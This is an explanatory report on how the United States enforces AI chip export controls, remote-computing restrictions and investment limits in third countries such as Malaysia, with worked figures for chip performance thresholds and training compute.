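# Enforcing AI development rules across borders: chip controls, service and financing limits, and cyber threats against unlicensed training

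## What does it mean to enforce AI rules in another country?

A state enforces AI rules in another country by using its control over chips, computing services, capital or markets to shape how people there develop AI. Lawyers call such rules extraterritorial because they govern conduct outside the state that wrote them. Most extraterritorial measures affecting AI are American. Their main target has been China since October 2022, when the US government banned the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone operating there.

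Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, ran chips from the American designer Nvidia in a data centre that the Malaysian conglomerate YTL built in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Five people told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran the chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. Alibaba and its customers could use the chips over a network, known as remote access, so they did not have to import them.

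A data centre in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, which largely left the renting of servers for AI training alone. In 2025, after press reports that Chinese engineers had trained AI models on rented servers in the country, the trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there. Data centres could make their own commercial decisions as long as they obeyed Malaysian law, according to w.media's *Pipeline data center projects unaffected by alleged Chinese AI training in Malaysia*. The Malaysian company YTL Power denies having helped China obtain Nvidia processors and says it complies with both Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

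The United States claims authority because of the chips, whose export is controlled by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced computing hardware to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, so shipping a chip to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore needed American permission. But until recently, US rules did not fully cover arrangements such as Megaspeed renting Alibaba time on chips that Megaspeed owned, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). A BIS rule of November 2026 now covers them by requiring a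 licence for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to make people obey them by searching, seizing, fining or arresting. States often prescribe rules for conduct abroad, on legal grounds that other states sometimes dispute. But a state may not enforce its rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. The United States may write a rule that covers a data center in Johor, for example, but its officials may not enter the building to count the servers or disconnect those that break the rule unless Malaysia agrees.

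The official can, however, act on people and goods within American reach without an inspector in Johor. Nvidia has its headquarters and much of its staff and money in the United States, so a US court can punish it for an unlawful sale. BIS can therefore require Nvidia to get a licence before it ships chips, and can set conditions in the licence on who uses them and where. The buyer in Malaysia accepts those terms because it wants the next shipment. If BIS comes to distrust the buyer, it adds the buyer to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties, and suppliers then need a licence to provide the buyer with controlled goods.

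On 18 November 2026, the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told local operators that they should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 23 November, the United States put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore). Alibaba disputed the listing of Apex and said that the company had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. By 24 November, Malaysia's investment agency was preparing to advise every data centre operator in the country not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

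That notice is advice and does not make the American list binding under Malaysian law. Operators still have a reason to follow it, because ignoring it would put their supply of American chips at risk. Earlier in the month, the minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Under such a law, Malaysian officials could gather information that American officials have no right to collect.

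Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion, compared with some RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Lenders add to the pressure. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with no clear way to comply with US rules could have trouble raising money. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, describes the country's data centres as having gone from coveted investments to risk assets, partly because US export controls impose compliance duties on host countries and operators. Malaysia is in this respect the typical third country, because it does much of the work of carrying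 out a measure that it did not impose and that is not mainly aimed at it.

This kind of pressure mainly affects future deliveries. A supplier can refuse to sell replacement chips, but switching off a machine already installed in another country is much harder. Some data centres may already hold chips that arrived without the required licence, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that BIS has told them they need not stop using or servicing the hardware until further notice.

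### Why AI gives suppliers such leverage

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software passes very large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The total is a product of four things:

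training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 would need more than 2,700 years to do the same work. Because real data centres mix chips of different makes and generations, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match them. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect how quickly a training run goes.

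In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) observe that frontier AI training requires many thousands of advanced chips. They think this probably makes today's projects easy for other countries to see and interfere with, but warn that this could change.

The inputs to AI training other than computing power, such as data and engineers, cross borders easily. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) cites reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. They had to rent computing power there, so they trained on roughly 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and took the results home. If each server held eight H100-class chips, a common arrangement but an assumption here, a month's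 work at 40 per cent of peak would come to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* similarly argues that China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, and that computing power is one of the few AI inputs that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls.

Very few companies can supply that hardware. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, according to Stanford AI Index figures reproduced by American Action Forum. American designs therefore accounted for 96 per cent, and China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These shares are by designer, not by owner or user, so Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre count towards Nvidia's 67 per cent whoever rents them.

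Nvidia designs its processors but has other companies make them, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside each processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC and the memory makers depend on a small group of equipment makers. The United States produced 41 per cent of the value added in chip-making equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan produced 24 per cent each. The largest suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells the latest extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns. Makers of cutting-edge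 AI chips need these machines.

The United States therefore has the most leverage in chip design and shares control of the other chokepoints with its allies. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of chokepoints and concludes that the United States cannot succeed without changing what other countries do. It can do some of this alone through its foreign direct product rule, which subjects foreign-made goods to US licensing when US technology or tools went into making them. None of the allies has a real equivalent. After the first controls in October 2022, a US official conceded to Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

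### The four levers

A state in this position has four means of pressure. It can withhold chips, or the machines and memory needed to make them, from buyers it distrusts. It can cut off services, meaning rented computing power and access to finished AI models, as the Trump administration did in 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can limit what its own investors put into AI companies abroad, as US Treasury rules have done since January 2025. And it can sabotage a training run it has failed to prevent, by cyberattack or other means, or threaten to do so, hoping the threat is enough.

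### Denying a rival, or holding everyone to a limit

A government can use any of these measures either to deny capability to a rival or to hold every country to a common limit. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, expressed the first aim in December 2023, when she said America was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Barnett and Scher have the second aim. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development anywhere, and at some point to use it to halt frontier work worldwide. They fear a catastrophe that any developer could cause, so their limit would apply to American companies as much as Chinese ones.

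Denial depends on who the customer is, while a common limit would depend on what the customer computes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters. A qualifying American company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with chips that an exporter would need a licence to sell to a Malaysian company, and this rule doesn't restrict what it trains on them. Under a common limit, anyone planning a run above a set number of FLOP would need approval or would have to give up the plan.

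Denial and a common limit also give the target different incentives. A country under denial has every reason to build its own chips, because the enforcers object to its being a rival and complying won't end the pressure. A country under a common limit can end the pressure by obeying, though it will want proof that the enforcers obey too. Denial can also succeed while everyone's models grow more dangerous, as long as the enforcers keep a wide lead, but a common limit fails as soon as anyone, including an enforcer, exceeds it.

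An unlicensed training run is one that exceeds a limit, or lacks an approval, that some authority claims to require. That claim may be disputed, since a non-party (a state that has not joined the agreement in question) could announce such a run openly and insist that it was lawful. A clandestine training run is an unlicensed run that its operator also tries to hide, so anyone who wants to stop it must find it first. It is hard to apply either term to the Johor case. The American rules applied to the hardware and the customer's nationality, and did not require approval for training itself. It is also unclear what anyone trained. Reuters reviewed records of 110 Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering US$13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found nothing in them to identify the end-users.

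Nearly all the American measures in force, including the chip and equipment controls, the headquarters test, the November 2026 rule on rented computing and the limits on investment, aim to deny rivals the means to develop advanced AI. Tang (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the United States is seeking to keep its edge over China. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to close a way round existing restrictions. In the same release, it committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", which is hard to reconcile with wanting less frontier training overall. The denial is only partial, since in January 2026 BIS moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced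 Computing Commodities* (2026).

Washington has come closer to a general rule once, with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It offered advanced American models and large chip clusters to destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The restriction on Anthropic's models was also based on a danger in the technology itself, namely the models' skill at cyberattack and a reported way around their safeguards, but it applied only to foreigners. Developers of any nationality must comply with the European Union's AI Act to sell in Europe. No measure in force in December 2026 caps the size of training runs for every country.

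## How do chip export controls reach into third countries?

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells servers to a cloud company in Jakarta, and each server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. Neither company is American, and the goods never pass through the United States, but the sale has needed an American licence since 19 November 2026. The obligations in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, continue to apply when a chip changes owner or country.

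### One sale, step by step

The distributor first has to classify the goods against the US Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area and is used to control some chips with a lower TPP. Without it, a company could split a powerful design into small chips that each stayed under the limit, then wire them together.

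Classification matters only if American law covers the goods. Goods made in the United States stay covered wherever they go. For goods made elsewhere, BIS relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule. As CSIS explains it, the rule covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or was made by equipment that is. TSMC's factories run on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the H100s made there meet the test. The rule became a major tool in 2020, when BIS applied it to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The version for AI chips at first covered only shipments to certain countries or to companies headquartered in them. Since January 2025 it has covered shipments to every country, including Indonesia.

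A foreign-made product can also come under American law because of its parts. The de minimis rule exempts a product from this if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. If a server sold for $300,000 and contained $45,000 of controlled American parts, the share would be 15 per cent, below the usual limit, so the parts alone would not bring the server under US law. The H100s inside would still be covered, because the direct product rule is a separate test with no minimum share. BIS has also removed the minimum for some foreign-made chip-making equipment, which since December 2024 has been covered if it contains even one American chip. BIS counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, a definition that CSIS concludes covers effectively every chip in the world.

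The shipment from Taiwan to Singapore is a reexport, the American term for a shipment from one foreign country to another, and so is the shipment on to Jakarta. BIS now requires a licence for both destinations. If the Jakarta company later handed the servers to another Indonesian firm, that would be an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence. Whoever moves the hardware is responsible for getting any required licence, even a company that has never dealt with Nvidia.

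The buyer's identity or plans can also trigger a licence requirement. End-user controls cover companies on the Entity List and companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, while end-use controls cover what the buyer plans to do with the goods. Before October 2022, according to CSIS, American end-use controls concerned only weapons of mass destruction. BIS then added the production of advanced chips in China. Its definition of advanced chips included processors at or below 16 nanometres, a label for how advanced the manufacturing process is. End-use controls generally apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the purpose, which under American law includes awareness that the purpose is highly probable. Not asking what the customer intends therefore gives a distributor little protection.

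The United States also restricts what its citizens and companies may do. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every item involved is foreign. The rule applies, for example, to an American engineer who works for a Chinese chipmaker. In October 2023, BIS exempted most individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in partner countries such as the Netherlands.

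### From limits on China to a worldwide quota

Four years earlier, the Jakarta sale would not have needed a licence. BIS created entries 3A090 and 4A090 in October 2022 and at first applied them only to China. The original test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link, left the arithmetic speed largely intact, and sold the modified chips to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. CSIS reports that BIS later judged such chips to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

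A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed that gap. BIS dropped the data-link test, added performance density, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries from which it thought chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It also introduced the headquarters test. Indonesia was not on the list, so a distributor still needed no licence to sell chips to an ordinary Indonesian buyer.

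In its last week in office, the Biden administration replaced the list of risky destinations with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips with few limits. BIS would normally refuse licences for the third tier, which included Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Every other country was in the second tier, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, India, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

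A second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That equals 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. A government could double the quota by making certain commitments to Washington. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls the system "a global rationing regime" and compares it to the one the Allied Powers eventually imposed in the First World War.

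Data-centre operators could get more chips by winning their own approval. A company headquartered in the first tier could apply to become a "universal" validated end user and then build in many countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. Other operators, including local ones in the second tier, could seek "national" approval. The BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* describes an intensive application that several government agencies would review.

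The Diffusion Rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that training produces. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, making it a rare American export control that depended on the size of a training run. It did not prohibit training runs of that size.

Companies and partner governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster recount, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months and caused confusion because, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, it had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from one section to another. An exporter could therefore suppose that BIS had stopped enforcing the test too. BIS rejected that reading in its May 2026 guidance, and Greenberg Traurig's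 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* observes that the pause was narrower than some in the industry had assumed.

### Sales to China and the rule on affiliates

Over the same period, the Trump administration allowed more sales to China itself. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fit under the October 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the entry would have covered it. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

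The H200 is a much larger concession than the H20, with nearly seven times its TPP and the same TPP as the H100. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The BIS rule that followed in January 2026 allows case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

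Under the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply of the chip, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and that the Chinese buyer has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each product, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there before they can go to China. BIS caps each product's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

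The administration has also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 to widen the Entity List. A listing does not automatically cover the named company's subsidiaries. The rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, alone or together, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of the Singapore distributor and another owned 25 per cent, suppliers would have to treat the distributor as listed.

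The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it. By then, President Trump had met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China had suspended its own new restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months and linked the decision to trade talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments therefore treat these controls as negotiable, which makes it harder for companies in third countries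 to predict which firms will be off limits. While the rule is suspended, BIS has to list subsidiaries one at a time.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It covers the rental of computing power to Chinese companies and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored the licence requirements for the older groups of risky destinations.

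The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the supplier files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS requires the licences because of the risk of diversion, but the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

The table below shows how each of these changes affects the Jakarta sale, assuming the buyer is not on the Entity List and plans no forbidden use.

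| From | Does the sale need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | No |
| November 2023 | Only if the buyer's headquarters or parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| January 2025 | Generally yes on paper, within Indonesia's quota, but BIS never enforced this |
| May 2025 | In practice, only if the buyer fails the headquarters test |
| 19 November 2026 | Yes, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent is in the United States |

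Part of the new BIS rule is directed at governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. A government that leaves the matter to its companies therefore risks its own trade. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials.

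A foundry, a factory that makes chips to order, may not know what a customer's design is for or who will end up with the product. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made foundries and the companies that package finished chips responsible for finding out. BIS presumes that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

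*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes three ways a manufacturer could do so. It could work for a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. It could check the chip itself, or have one of 24 approved packaging companies confirm that the chip held fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Small design companies without approval relied mostly on the transistor checks.

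Since November, designers that are based in the five countries or the older risk groups, or have a parent company there, can no longer use those checks and must have approved or authorised status. BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay below the transistor limit, and ordering them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. The change also affects honest designers, such as a Singapore start-up that wants Samsung to make an advanced processor in South Korea. The start-up now depends on a decision in Washington, even if it designed the processor entirely itself. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, so the country's chip industry could lose orders.

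BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, country quotas and control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for AI chips, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a major development. BIS can therefore extend license requirements to another country without first establishing that chips made in Taiwan fall under American law.

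### Chips in exchange for promises

A licence requirement lets the US government attach conditions to chip access. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, when American officials feared that Gulf data centres would help China. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove the Huawei equipment it had used and sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security commitments that the US and UAE governments supported.

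During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Saudi Arabia offered mainly money, pledging to invest $600 billion in the United States and raising the figure to almost $1 trillion in November 2025.

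That month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each GB300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so each company's allowance exceeds 1.2 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire second-tier country 790 million TPP, or about 1.6 billion if its government made the required commitments.

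The Gulf states got more chips by negotiating than they would have under the standard quota, but later deliveries depend on keeping Washington satisfied. Few second-tier countries could make a comparable offer. Indonesia, for example, has no sovereign fund able to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in American industry. The published promises cover investment, security and diversion. They do not cap the size of G42's or Humain's training runs, so they do not amount to a common safety limit, though a government that wanted one could add it to the same kind of licence.

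### Why Washington needs allies

The direct product rule lets the United States regulate a Dutch or Japanese machine without either country's consent, but using it against an ally strains diplomatic relations. When BIS extended the rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from both countries, which had adopted their own controls. Allied officials also have powers at home that American officials lack, such as inspecting a factory or stopping a shipment at the port. Commerce Secretary Raimondo said that month that she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

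The international arrangements for coordinating export controls are too slow for chips. The main one for technology with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Adding an item to its control list requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls directed against any particular state. The United States has therefore had to persuade allies to act under their own laws, which CSIS finds much narrower than US law.

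| Power | United States | Netherlands, under national and EU law | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict goods that are not on international lists | Yes | Yes, but the EU itself cannot require chip controls | Generally yes |
| Restrict sales to named foreign companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Yes, but more narrowly |
| Restrict sales for uses other than weapons and the military | Yes | Possibly | No |
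| Restrict goods made in other countries | Yes, through the direct product rule | No | No meaningful equivalent |

Allies have used the first of these powers. In June 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced chip-making equipment, relying on an EU provision that lets member states add controls for public security. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law. Copying the Entity List would have been harder for both countries. Japan's list of foreign end users covers only companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS surveyed allied controls, no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list.

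Wider legal powers would not fully close the gap, which CSIS attributes partly to allies' limited enforcement capacity and partly to their reluctance to act. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Samsung all earn money in China, and Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened governments that consider joining the American controls.

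## Can a state cut off rented computing power and AI services abroad?

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or change hands. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, the chips do neither, because the company's engineers send data and instructions to them over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre could therefore lawfully rent chips to a customer that was barred from buying them.

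### Attempts before November 2026

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. A provider would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses, and check who really owned the account. It would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the training reports. Even if finished, the proposed rule would not have covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company with its own servers, because it applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers.

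The Diffusion Rule addressed renting through conditions on chip purchases. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, certain buyers had to certify that they would not transfer computing power outside a group of partner countries, even by renting it out. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned whether buyers would keep such promises.

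When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued narrower guidance. Under it, an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a commercial chatbot on the same chips remained outside the controls.

BIS went further in restricting remote use where it could attach conditions to an export licence. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, reproduced in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese groups' overseas subsidiaries covered only chips supplied to those subsidiaries, which could still rent chips owned by others.

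Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It would extend the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers to cover remote access. BIS could then require a licence for remote access to a chip, regardless of where the chip was or how long it had been there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists the bill among legislation still to come as of 4 December 2026.

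The gap lasted partly because administration officials disagreed about closing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months and Commerce had stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS's announcement attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the attribution unprecedented and took it as proof that the White House had forced the rule on Commerce.

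### How the November 2026 rule works

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. BIS decides applications case by case.

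Under the rule, BIS still regulates the movement of the chip, and the planned rental triggers the licence requirement. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) overstates the change by describing the rule as treating remote access as an export.

Export controls do not cover a chip sent from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia, because it never leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The abandoned customer-identification proposal would at least have given officials information about foreign customers who rented from American providers.

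The rule does apply to a data centre that later changes its customers. Suppose a French company buys 2,000 H100s to serve French banks, then leases 1,000 of them to a Beijing start-up a year later. The chips stay in the same racks, but the new use counts as an in-country transfer, so the French company would need a licence for the lease. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale.

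The de minimis rule provides no exemption, because section 744.24 applies however small the share of American content. If a supplier knows of a prohibited use, covered American items remain controlled even after another manufacturer builds them into its own product.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion therefore cannot assume that BIS regards their past rentals as lawful.

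Computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users, is exempt. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can also train language models, and cloud providers do not normally see what their customers compute.

### What 12 million TPP buys

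An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), these chips would perform:

760 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, or internal numbers, for each token. The main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A customer just under the threshold could match that in a little over four months. The same customer would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount of training computation at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

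Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit falls to 333 chips. The total computing allowed stays almost the same, because each B200 does more than twice the work of an H100. Nvidia sells its GB300 chips, each with a TPP of at least 36,000, in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed the threshold.

The precision of the arithmetic matters more than the model of chip. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16 bits, even though it works twice as fast at 8 bits. A customer that trains at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did for much of V3's training, could get up to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the same 760 chips in the same 100 days.

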